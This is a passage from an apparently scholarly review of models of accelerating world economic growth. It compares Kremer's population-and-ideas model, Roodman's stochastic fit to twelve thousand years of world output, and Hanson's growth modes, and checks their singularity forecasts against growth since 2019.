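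The two figures differ so much because research effort grew far faster than population in the twentieth century, as a rising share of resources went into research. Kremer's ratio counts the progress from this shift as a result of population growth, which makes ideas look too easy to find. Bloom's figure avoids that mistake but describes a modern economy with laboratories and specialists. There are no comparable records of research effort by ancient farmers, and φ may have been quite different when most improvements came from people tinkering with their own work.

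Roodman answered the pessimistic estimates by questioning the land share instead. If the fixed-resource share is 0.1, the condition holds for any φ above −9. He also recalculated Bloom's figure for a model in which research uses output rather than researchers' time, and got φ = −3.0, which is lower than −2.1 but still far above −9.

This reply works if a land share of 0.1 is about right. Kremer regarded one-third as a generous estimate, because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half the crop and even very poor economies include work other than farming. He used 0.1 as an example when he separated land from tools and other capital, which grow along with output. However, neither he nor Roodman measured the share for ancient economies. At φ = −2.1, a *B* as high as Roodman's estimate of 0.55 requires a land share of no more than about 0.15.

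### Kremer's regressions

Kremer also estimated *B* directly by fitting the general equation to his million-year population series. He weighted each period by its length, reasoning that random shocks average out over long periods. This gave *B* = 1.03 for data up to 1980 and 1.22 for data up to 1960, before population growth levelled off. Without the weights, the corresponding estimates were 1.43 and 0.91. Kremer advised treating all four estimates with caution, because a wide range of values fitted the data almost equally well.

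The three periods before 10,000 BCE, for which Kremer used Deevey's guesses, make up about 99% of the series by length, so they get most of the weight. They fix the estimated growth rate of a very small population at close to zero, and the remaining 1% determines how growth rises with population.

Birchenall fitted a hyperbolic curve to much the same data and found that the result depended on where the series ended. His estimates imply a *B* of about 0.92 for the full series and 0.43 for the series up to 200 BCE, but −0.03 for the series up to 1500. Extrapolating from the last of these would have predicted fewer than a billion people in 2000. Kremer had anticipated the objection that only modern data support the model. In his weighted regressions, larger populations went with significantly faster growth in every sample ending after 4000 BCE. But the population figures provide the weakest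 evidence for the period in dispute.

### Regions cut off from one another

Kremer's second test compares regions instead of relying on the long series of dates. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, north-east of Tasmania. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have pulled ahead by about 1500, when European voyages reconnected the Old World with the Americas.

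| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone tools |
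| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | None | 0 | Inhabitants died out after about 4,000 years |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area. Kremer calculated that if technology were independent of initial population, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included. He used a low population figure for the Americas, but the ranking does not depend on it. Even the highest estimates, around 100 million, would give the Americas fewer people per square kilometre than the Old World.

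These odds assume that every order would be equally likely if population had no effect. But a larger landmass also tends to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and this alone would favour the Old World.

The model predicts the sizes of the gaps less well than their order. Kremer chose the constant r/(1−a) so that the model gave the right population for the Old World in 1500. It then predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate. The constant was also more than six times the value from his world population regressions. It implies that the Old World's population was growing by almost 1.4% a year in 1500, when world population was growing by about 0.25%, and would become infinite around 1573. Kremer suggested several reasons for the mismatch, including too low a starting population and slow diffusion of technology within regions.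 Using a starting population of 10 million and separating sub-Saharan Africa from the rest of the Old World raised the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2.

Tasmania also shows that the feedback can run in reverse. Its people once made bone tools and later lost the skill. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole, but they can greatly change the outcome of a model that includes them. Roodman simulated an economy in which technology, capital, skills and population all decay unless people renew them. In two runs whose starting levels of technology, capital and skills differed by about 0.3%, one economy took off around 1800 and the other fell into a poverty trap.

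### Sub-Saharan Africa and the Americas

Birchenall tried to remove the Old World's geographical advantages by comparing sub-Saharan Africa with South and Central America. Both regions run mainly north to south and cross the Equator, and both had few animals suitable for domestication. Farming began independently in both about 4,000 to 5,000 years ago. He argued that if population drives invention, the region with more people should have become more sophisticated by 1500.

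| | Sub-Saharan Africa | South and Central America |
|---|---|---|
| Land area | 25 million km² | 20 million km² |
| Population in 400 BCE (Biraben) | 7 million | 7 million |
| Population in 1500 (Biraben) | 78 million | 39 million |
| Population in 1500 (McEvedy and Jones) | 38 million | 13 million |
| Cities above 20,000 people in 800 | 5 | 10 |
| Cities above 20,000 people in 1500 | 24 | 16 |
| Cities above 40,000 people in 1500 | 6 | 6 |

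Africa had two to three times as many people in 1500. It also had more cities, but Birchenall attributed most of them to contact with the Islamic world and other outsiders. Leaving those out, he counted eight African cities above 20,000 people, half as many as in South and Central America. The Incas had a well-developed foot plough, and the Aztecs had floating gardens, while African farming had no equivalent of either.

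This is a fairer comparison than Kremer's, but cities are a questionable measure of technology. Birchenall himself noted that Africans seem to have developed ironworking independently, which nobody in the Americas did. More importantly, technology in Kremer's model is whatever allows more people to live on the same land. By that standard Africa was ahead, with 1.5 to 3.1 people per square kilometre in 1500, compared with 0.7 to 2.0 in South and Central America. Birchenall attributed Africa's growth mainly to Bantu-speaking farmers who spread agriculture across the continent, which in Kremer's terms is a useful idea reaching more people.

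Birchenall also compared when farming began in different regions. The genetic evidence, though ambiguous, suggests that Africa had the largest population before agriculture. Yet farming began there only about 4,000 years ago, compared with 10,000 in the Near East. He proposed that people who are good at one way of life have less reason to take up the next, so major inventions tend to come from backward regions. If so, a large population could speed up ordinary improvements without making revolutions like farming more likely.

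### Growth without new inventions

The regional comparisons don't show how much premodern growth came from invention. Garfinkel, who described his reading on the history of agriculture as shallow, thought Kremer's model probably overstates invention's share. In China between 200 and 1800 CE, as he recalled from one economic history, much of the growth came from new crops, land reclamation and expanding markets, while better machines and methods seem to have mattered less. Farmers adopted fast-ripening rice from Champa, in present-day Vietnam, and later planted American crops on land where rice and wheat would not grow.

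Roodman replied that "technology" in economics covers anything that changes how much a society produces from given inputs, including its institutions and culture. A larger population may contain more societies trying out different arrangements, which others can copy. Garfinkel doubted that institutions and culture accumulate the way inventions do.

The Chinese examples count against the model to different degrees. Planting a foreign crop is a clear case of many people using one idea, but American crops reached China because of Columbus's voyages, and a larger Chinese population would not have brought them sooner. Clearing land lets population grow without any new idea, but it also means that land is no longer a fixed input. This lowers the land share and makes the acceleration condition easier to meet until the usable land runs out.

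Garfinkel also offered a thought experiment, which he admitted was unfair to Kremer, about a world in 10,000 BCE with today's population. If φ is even slightly below 1, the model implies that these hunter-gatherers would soon progress faster than people do now, because they would have just as many potential inventors and all the easy discoveries still ahead of them. This is hard to believe, because they would lack writing, schools and long-distance trade, which help inventors build on each other's work. Kremer himself suggested that φ might have been unusually high for some groups of related inventions, such as those of the industrial revolution. But if φ changed between eras, growth could have come in bursts, and no single value of *B* would describe the whole record.

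## Roodman's fit to twelve thousand years of world output

Kremer's regressions left the scale exponent *B* uncertain and treated plagues, wars and lucky inventions as errors around a smooth curve. Roodman instead built a model in which each shock changes the growth that follows it, and fitted the model to GWP since 10,000 BCE. His preferred run, which produced the *B* of 0.55 used so far, gives a median singularity date of 2047. He finished the paper in June 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, so there are now several years of later growth to test the model against.

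He chose GWP over population because he thought output better indicated a society's capacity to innovate. He preferred to start in 10,000 BCE partly because older figures are even more speculative, and partly because language, which he dated to 40,000–50,000 years ago, probably changed how ideas spread.

### The trouble with ordinary curve fitting

Kremer calculated population growth between each pair of dates and fitted a curve to those growth rates by nonlinear least squares. This method treats any gap between the curve and the data as a random error that affects only one interval.

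In a hyperbolic process, errors persist. Suppose *B* = 1 and an economy of size 100 is expected to grow by 10% over five years, but luck adds or subtracts five percentage points, so it ends up at 115 or 105. Because the growth rate depends on size, the lucky economy is then expected to grow by 11.5% over the next five years and the unlucky one by 10.5%.

The method is therefore inconsistent. If simple errors correctly describe five-year intervals, they cannot also describe ten-year intervals, because luck in the first five years alters growth in the next five. The problem is worst for the oldest data. The last two dates in the GWP series are only nine years apart, but the first two are 5,000 years apart, which is long enough for early luck to determine whether an economy takes off.

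To see how much this matters, Roodman generated 10,000 artificial histories with a known *B* of 0.552 and estimated *B* from each. Least squares overestimated *B* by only 0.019 on average, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for his own method. He acknowledged that theory guaranteed this result, because the histories came from his own model. The exercise suggests that the inconsistency makes estimates less precise without biasing them much.

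### A model with random shocks

Roodman's equation adds decay and luck to the hyperbolic one:

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

*Y* is GWP, *dt* is a very short stretch of time, and *dW* is a random push that averages zero and is independent of every earlier push. The model has four parameters:

- *s* and *B*, the pace and the scale exponent, work as they do in the hyperbolic equation.
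- δ is a percentage drift that does not depend on size. If it is negative, it represents decay, such as forgotten skills and worn-out tools.
- σ sets the size of the random shocks.

When δ is negative, growth and decay balance at a size of (−δ/s)^(1/B). An economy above that size tends to grow at an accelerating rate and one below it tends to shrink, although shocks can push either across the threshold.

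Roodman chose the square root in the last term for convenience. It lets him replace *Y* with X = Y^(−B), which turns the equation into one that mathematicians solved in 1951 and that economists use in finance. Without shocks or decay, *X* falls in a straight line, and output becomes infinite when *X* reaches zero. With shocks, *X* fluctuates as it falls, and a formula gives the probability that it has reached zero by any given date. Roodman could then find the parameter values that made the observed series most probable, calculating the probability of each observation given the one before. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

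### The estimates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data. The table's last column gives the growth rate at which the 1/(B × growth rate) rule, counting from 2019, produces the median date.

| Data begin | Figures after 1950 | B | Median singularity date | Implied growth in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 2060 | 4.7% |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 7.2% |
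| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 2073 | 4.3% |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | 6.5% |

The median date is the year by which output has reached infinity in half of the model's possible futures. In his essay, Roodman gave the preferred date a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median, not the possibility that the model is wrong.

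Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. In the preferred run, however, the probability that the economy never explodes, starting from its size in 2019, is about 1 in 10^69. The probability is so small because the balance point between growth and decay is $69 million a year, roughly the output of 170,000 people living at subsistence. To avoid an explosion, the economy would need a run of bad luck that shrank it to about a millionth of its present size. This probability follows from the equation and is little guide to the real economy, because the model has no term for resource limits, falling birth rates or anything else that might stop growth from accelerating.

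All four versions firmly reject exponential growth, but the exponential model in the test is easy to reject. It has a single underlying growth rate for the entire series, and few people believe that the rate was the same in the Stone Age and the twentieth century.

**Annual or ten-yearly figures.** Using annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 lowers *B* and delays the date by 19 years in the longer series and 26 in the shorter one. Roodman suspected that annual figures distort the fit. A modern economy that departs slightly from its trend usually returns to it, growing faster after a dip and slower after a boom. This makes growth seem to respond less to the economy's size than it does over the long run. That is a reasonable argument for ten-yearly figures, but he also noted that the spacing of the data would not matter if the model were correct. The large effect of spacing is therefore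 evidence that the model describes modern growth badly.

When fitted to a longer series that starts in one million BCE and includes annual modern figures, the model gives early humans a 97.8% chance of never taking off. Only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Roodman suggested that either humanity was extremely lucky, and only lucky populations survive to study their history, or the model is incomplete. The result also depends heavily on Deevey's guess of 125,000 people in one million BCE. At $400 each, they would have produced $50 million a year, below the estimated balance point of $77 million. A guess of 250,000 would have put humanity above it at the start.

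**Research returns.** Roodman also worked out what *B* implies about φ, the exponent for how far past ideas help or hinder new ones. If every input responds to output and research uses output instead of researchers' time, then approximately

φ = 2B − 1/(2B)

With *B* = 0.55, φ is about 0.2, and the margin of error includes zero. He concluded that ideas may have become harder to find in the past fifty years, but that there is no clear trend over the longer run. Setting φ to −3.0, his figure from modern American data, lowers *B* to 0.15. Growth would still accelerate, but an economy growing at 3% a year would be about 220 years from the singularity date. Anyone who thinks modern research is a better guide to the future than ancient farming should therefore expect a much later date, even if the rest of the model is right.

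### Changing the data

Because the ancient estimates are so poor, Roodman tested how errors in them would affect the fit, using the error ranges that HYDE's compilers suggested. Reducing every figure in the GWP series, with the oldest cut to 37% of its original value and the newest to 99%, lowered *B* to 0.49 and moved the median date to 2050. Raising the figures by the same factors, which made the oldest 2.7 times as large, gave a *B* of 0.62 and a median date of 2043.

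A shift of three or four years suggests that the result would change little if the ancient figures were all too high or all too low. But the test moves neighbouring figures together, so it does not cover errors at single dates. An error in the 1 CE figure alone could remove the acceleration before 1500.

The choice of income estimates matters more. With both series ending in 2000, replacing Roodman's figures with De Long's lowered *B* from 0.60 to 0.52 and moved the median date from 2031 to 2022.

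He also fitted the model to other quantities, using data from 10,000 BCE.

| Series | B | Median singularity date | Standard error of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 years |
| World output per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 years |
| French output per person | 0.95 | 2065 | 43 years |

Population and GWP have almost the same *B*, as expected from how Roodman built the GWP series. Yet their dates are 128 years apart, mainly because population growth has slowed much more than output growth since the 1960s. Using population instead of GWP therefore shifts the date far more than the errors that Roodman's scaling test allowed for.

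The model fits output per person poorly. Incomes stayed almost flat for millennia and then rose suddenly, and the model can reproduce that rise only with a high *B*. When Roodman ran these fitted models forward from 10,000 BCE, the typical simulated economy reached infinite income before 6600 BCE. He had warned that the equation suits income per person less well, because a society reinvests its total output, not its average income.

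### Where the model goes wrong

Most of the real GWP series lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 paths simulated from the preferred run, and Roodman called the model the best statistical description of world economic history he had seen. But the simulated paths vary enormously. Of the twenty he plotted, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. A model that allows such different histories should be able to place the actual one near the middle once it has been fitted to it.

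In a harder test, Roodman fit the model only to data before a given date and checked where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes, repeating this for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulated outcomes, in no particular order. Instead, GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though each new fit included the fast growth that came before. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

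The next table shows the same problem in growth rates. The middle column gives the annual growth that the preferred estimates imply for each period, given the size of the economy at the start of the period and no random shocks. The last column gives actual growth in Roodman's series.

| Period | Predicted growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
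| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.5% | 3.6% |

Predicted growth rises in every row because each period began with a larger economy than the last. Actual growth rose much faster than predicted until the 1960s and then fell back. Roodman found the same pattern in his own checks, where successive observations fell steadily lower within their predicted ranges from 1960. The curve matches the size of the economy in 2019 only because about a century and a half of underestimates preceded four decades of overestimates.

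That is also why 2047 looks too early. With *B* = 0.55, a singularity 28 years after 2019 requires growth in 2019 of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%. GWP grew by about 3% that year, which would put the singularity 61 years away, in 2080. All four dates in Roodman's table of results have this problem to some degree, since even the latest, 2073, implies growth of 4.3%.

Another weakness is the size of the shocks. The form that makes the equation solvable also makes shocks grow faster than the economy. With the preferred estimates, a typical year's shock is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE but about 10% in 2019. This seems backwards, because epidemics and famines hit early societies harder. In Roodman's annual figures from 1950 to 2019, world growth ranged from −0.7% to 7.3%, and output shrank only once, in 2009. Roodman warned that the fixed form might misrepresent the randomness in economic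 history. Shocks this large also make the model hard to refute, because they allow for many years of slow growth.

### Growth since 2019

The years since Roodman's last observation illustrate this. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), world output shrank by 2.7% in 2020, rebounded by 6.7% in 2021, and then grew by 3.3% to 3.8% each year through 2025. The table below also includes the IMF's forecast of 3.1% for 2026.

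| | Growth in GWP, 2019–2025 | Growth in GWP, 2019–2026 | Growth rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred curve, without shocks | 55% | 68% | 8.7% |
| IMF | 19% | 23% | 3.1% |

The pandemic explains little of the gap. If output had grown by 3.5% in both 2020 and 2021, the total increase by 2026 would be about 27% instead of 23%.

Even so, this does not decisively refute the model. Its shocks are so large that, by a rough calculation, the actual size of the economy in 2026 is at around the 16th percentile of what the model would have predicted from 2019. One result that low would be unremarkable, but several earlier results were also lower than the model predicted.

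The slow growth also barely affects the forecast if the model's estimates stay the same. The model predicts growth from the size of the economy and doesn't directly use its recent growth rate, so restarting it from the 2026 level moves the median date only from 2047 to about 2051. Refitting the model moves the date more. Roodman's median date was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, so adding nineteen years of data moved it back sixteen years.

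### Why recent growth has been steady

Davidson spent the early part of his work on explosive growth studying Roodman's model. At first he thought it deserved more weight than ordinary forecasts, because it makes technical progress depend on the economy instead of fixing the rate in advance.

Davidson changed his mind because another family of models also explains the steady growth. In these *semi-endogenous* models, research drives technology but ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires a steadily growing number of researchers, which the twentieth century roughly had. The same models can produce acceleration before 1900, when extra output still led to extra people. He concluded that they fit the older data about as well as Roodman's model and the recent data better.

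The main difference concerns population. Roodman's single equation has no separate population term, but the fuller theory behind it assumes that higher output leads to more people. Davidson dated the end of that relationship to about 1880. In his view, a model that still assumes it will predict too much growth as long as birth rates don't rise with income. He also pointed out that such a model cannot reliably forecast when something might restore the relationship, because it assumes the relationship already holds.

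Roodman had anticipated part of this criticism. He thought population growth was the most plausible source of steady economic growth, but doubted that it fitted the American record. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. He therefore could not rule out that two centuries of steady growth were a temporary departure from a longer acceleration.

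The objection is weaker than it looks, because semi-endogenous models depend on the number of researchers, which can grow much faster than population while the share of people in research rises. American firms can also use ideas from abroad. But that share cannot rise forever. If world population also stops growing, these models predict that growth will gradually slow, so they do not support a forecast of 3% annual growth indefinitely either.

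Davidson also calculated what happens if the model starts from a more realistic growth rate. Without adjustment, it predicts about 7% growth for 2020 and gives even odds of 30% growth by 2043. Richer economies had recently grown at about 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes about as many doublings as going from 7% to 24%, so the model starts about halfway to explosive growth. It also skips the slower half, since each doubling of the growth rate takes less time than the one before. When Davidson lowered 2020 growth to 2%, the median date for 30% growth moved to 2110 or later. With 3.5%, close to the recent world average, it moved to about 2075.

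He gave the adjusted versions more weight than the original as a guide to the next few decades, though he did not regard them as better models, since they would overcorrect if recent decades had been unusually slow. He thought the original was useful mainly as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically, and that its timing was too aggressive.

### Instability instead of infinity

Roodman did not believe the 2047 date, but he concluded from the exercise that economies are less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

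Roodman's reasoning relies on theory as well as the fit. In the standard growth model, which Solow developed in the 1950s, the economy can use output to build more factories and train more workers, but population and technology grow at rates the economist sets in advance, which leads to steady growth. Roodman instead let output affect every input. Under most plausible assumptions, steady growth then became impossible, and the economy either accelerated or decayed.

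Roodman illustrated the acceleration with an economy that has one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double every input, including technology. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from two units to six. Tripling them all multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with a factor of four in the previous generation.

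The example shows how strong the feedback can be, but it assumes that a unit of investment always buys the same amount of technology. It also assumes that extra output still creates extra workers, the assumption Davidson rejected.

Instability can also end in collapse. Roodman ran one simulation with a depletable stock of resources, which replenished itself by 0.1% a year while production used it up. At first the slow replenishment helped, and the take-off came about a thousand years earlier than in the same simulation with fixed resources. Then production grew so fast that it exhausted the stock, and output fell almost to zero. Roodman hoped this scenario was unrealistic, and mentioned pandemics, nuclear winter and a disaster involving AI as other ways growth could end badly. He thought AI was the most likely cause if growth accelerated instead.

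The simulation is only weak evidence that collapse is likely. Resources matter little to production in the model until they are nearly gone, since halving the stock lowers output by only about 7%. Output collapses because each unit of it uses up the same amount of resources, however scarce they become. As Roodman acknowledged, real people would respond to the shortage. If they cut resource use per unit of output as fast as output grew, total use would stay constant instead of rising with output.

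## One accelerating curve or a few separate jumps

Roodman's model treats history as one noisy acceleration, yet growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than the earlier record implied. Large shocks could explain this, or the growth rate may have stayed roughly steady for long periods and jumped between them. Hanson worked out this second account in the most detail, and it leads to a more extreme forecast than the hyperbola does.

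### Hanson's three modes

A *growth mode* is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly constant percentage rate. Hanson fitted a sequence of modes to 54 estimates of world product over two million years. At first he added exponentials together. Each starts tiny but grows faster than the one before, so each eventually becomes the largest part of the total. With four exponentials the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which went to infinity in 2004. However, one of the four, which doubled every 58 years and became the largest around 1730, matched no recognisable stage of history. It seemed to appear only because industry replaced farming more gradually than a plain sum of exponentials allows.

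Hanson therefore combined the modes with a formula that allows both sudden and slow transitions. If *x* is the size of the old mode and *y* the size of the new one, the whole economy is

(x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the plain sum. As *p* rises, the result approaches the larger mode, so the economy switches more abruptly from one growth rate to the other. As *p* falls towards zero, the change takes longer. Hanson estimated *p* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for that of industry. He suggested that farming displaced hunting because both needed the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry.

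Three modes were now enough. The table shows this version, which Hanson preferred, along with the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Growth during the mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | About 16 doublings of brain size | Unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 doublings (480-fold) | 150-fold |
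| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 doublings (190-fold) | 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | More than 9.2 doublings (590-fold) | 140-fold |

To make a forecast, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the last three. Dividing the current mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by the factor of each speed-up gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In an illustration where the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, the economy grows more in the following six years than it had in the previous two million. In the abstract of his final version, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

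### How much the pattern can support

Three similar ratios are not much evidence, and one of them compares the size of animal brains with the size of an economy, which Hanson admitted were not directly comparable. The other two are transitions within human history, and the growth rate of the hunting mode depends on very uncertain population estimates. If 10,000 people living 200,000 years ago had become 10 million by 10,000 BCE, the hunting population would have doubled every 19,000 years, farming would have been only 21 times faster, and Hanson's method would put the next doubling time anywhere from one day to nearly four months.

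The figure for industry matters even more, because it enters the calculation twice. If the next speed-up equals the last one, then

next doubling time = (industry's doubling time)² / farming's doubling time

With a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, this gives 16 days. But the world economy has never doubled that fast. Even at the 5% growth of the 1960s, it would have needed 14 years. Hanson's 6.3 years is the doubling time that industry should reach once it has fully taken over. Using the doubling time he observed, about 15 years, gives three months, and using today's 23 years gives about seven months. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave an earlier forecast of one month to four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, which is too low to count as explosive.

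Applied during the farming era, the method would have predicted an industrial doubling time of 3.7 to 6 years by repeating the two earlier speed-ups. That is much shorter than any doubling time the world has seen. Assuming that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting, the method would also have predicted that industry would become dominant around 3200 CE, not 2020. An error of only 1.3 doublings makes that date almost 1,200 years late, because each farming-era doubling took nine centuries.

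Hanson ran a test using only the data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold growth in his series. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put industry's dominance at 2060 instead of 2020. The first result is impressive, but it concerns a transition that was already well under way in 1900, so it is little evidence of whether anyone could predict a mode that has not yet started.

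The preferred version has done worse since. When two modes are equally large, the formula makes the economy grow at the average of their rates. This implies growth of about 5.7% a year in 2020, rising towards 11.6%. For 2026 it implies 5.9%, compared with the IMF's forecast of 3.1%. Hanson's data include an allowance for new kinds of goods, which adds roughly 0.7 points a year to measured growth, but this explains only a quarter of the gap. So the model made of steady modes, like the hyperbola, predicts faster growth than recent decades have shown.

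Hanson's dates for the next transition depend on the same missing acceleration. The economy had already grown more under industry than under either earlier mode, so by that measure the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson then counted only growth after industry became dominant, which gave 2067 or 2075. Those dates assume that the economy doubles every 6.3 years from 2020 onwards. If it keeps doubling every 23 years, the dates become about 2190 and 2220.

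In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson tested his model against the distant past. The model implied that growth had sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cited new finds that fitted this, including stone-pointed spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of artefacts typical of much later sites. But a hyperbolic curve also predicts a gradual build-up, and such a build-up is hard to reconcile with his own estimates, in which farming arrived much more abruptly than industry.

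### A staircase along the same slope

The growth rate jumps between Hanson's modes, but on average it rises with the size of the economy about as fast as on a hyperbolic curve with a scale exponent *B* near 0.9. *B* is the number of times the growth rate doubles for each doubling of the economy. In Hanson's table, the economy doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times, which gives an average *B* of 0.89. The step from farming to industry gives 0.95.

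Roodman pointed out in the discussion of Garfinkel's paper that if the series of growth modes continued, output would also reach infinity at a finite date, because each mode would last less than a hundredth as long as the one before. After a mode in which output doubles every few weeks, the next could arrive within days and double output in seconds.

Hanson's explanation for the jumps also resembles the theory behind the hyperbola. He suggested that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy makes more attempts at finding one. In both cases, as in Kremer's model, growth speeds up because the economy has become larger, but it speeds up in bursts.

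If growth followed a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate should have risen throughout the farming era, but if it sped up in a few separate jumps, the rate should have stayed flat during that era because it fell between jumps.

### The record before 1750

*Does economic history point toward a singularity* tests this with the standard population figures. Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to data starting in 10,000 BCE, then added one date at a time to see how the estimate of *B* changed. The estimate was not significantly above zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so the figures were compatible with slowing, exponential, or moderately accelerating growth.

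The result changed when Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, as Kremer had. *B* was then significantly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. In Kremer's table, population rises only from 4 million to 5 million in those five thousand years, so the smallest population is paired with very slow growth. When Garfinkel removed that interval, *B* was again not clearly positive until around the industrial revolution.

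He also explained why a positive *B* for the full record proves little. If a population did not grow before 1700 and then grew at a steady 2% a year, its history would contain one jump and no gradual acceleration. A regression would still find *B* well above zero, because the population was larger in the period when it grew faster.

Birchenall showed that a few jumps can match the same data well. He used three constant rates of population growth: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% from then until 300 years ago, and 0.7% since. He called the fit remarkably good. He also plotted growth against population up to 1400 and saw no strong relationship. Growth slowed between 200 BCE and 1500. If the earlier trend had continued, the world would have reached its present population by about the year 1000.

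Birchenall's rates also undermine the regularity in Hanson's table. The first jump multiplies population growth by 125 and the second by only 14, whereas Hanson's two jumps multiply output growth by 250 and 140. The second jump is much larger in output growth because incomes rose along with population after 1800, and because Hanson used a projected rate for industry.

None of this shows that growth was flat before 1750. An interval of −0.2 to 0.5 includes a *B* of 0.4, which would still produce a singularity. Garfinkel himself described many of the data points as close to "armchair guesses" and thought that little could be concluded from them either way.

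### Christiano's case for a smooth curve

If the old figures are nearly worthless, the choice depends more on which shape seemed likelier before seeing the data. Christiano argued for continuous acceleration on these grounds. Three exponentials have more parameters than one hyperbolic curve (eight in Hanson's versions, against three in the basic hyperbolic curve), so they should fit better even if they are wrong. Christiano also suspected that people take separate jumps seriously only because they have heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution. He argued that someone who distrusts the ancient data as guesswork should distrust that account too.

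His second argument is that three exponentials fit the better-documented period after 1500 terribly. For example, Birchenall's last rate, population growth of 0.7% a year, is a fair average for the past three centuries, but the actual rate reached 1.8% by 1950. A single jump does not describe growth that sped up over several centuries.

Garfinkel replied that the transition to an industrial economy could have taken a few hundred years, and that nobody should expect world output to follow a neat formula while new techniques spread unevenly between countries. American crops also raised population in Europe and Asia after 1500, which he regarded as something of a fluke. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test, because a jump that may last three centuries and take any shape rules out very little.

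Christiano also projected growth backward. If world population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000. With 170 million people in 1 CE, that would imply a world population of only 13,000 in 10,000 BCE. Growth must therefore have been slower in the earlier period.

The standard figures show population growing about 3.6-fold, from 170 million to 610 million, rather than fivefold, which lowers the factor to about 1,800. Growth was already picking up in the two centuries before 1700, so stopping in 1500, when Kremer's population was 2.5 times its level in 1 CE, reduces the factor to about 450. That is still more than the roughly 42-fold increase in Kremer's data over those 10,000 years, but Christiano acknowledged that an error in the figure for 1 CE could account for the gap. If population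 only doubled between 1 and 1500, the factor falls to about 100, which he found far more plausible. The argument is therefore good evidence that growth accelerated at some point before 1700, but weak evidence that the acceleration began before 1500.

### Roodman on what counts as a good fit

Garfinkel accepted Roodman's point that the test should be whether *B* exceeds 0, not whether it equals 1. He said that with perfect data he would count the record from 5000 BCE to 1700 as consistent with the hyperbolic account if *B* was not significantly below 0.5.

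Roodman also complained that almost nobody in this debate says what kind of errors a model allows. If we assume only that population follows some curve plus an error, every curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline, because the error can absorb any difference. Statisticians usually assume that errors are independent of one another. A curve of the wrong shape violates this assumption, because it will be too low for centuries at a time and too high for others. Kremer checked for this, but Hanson did not.

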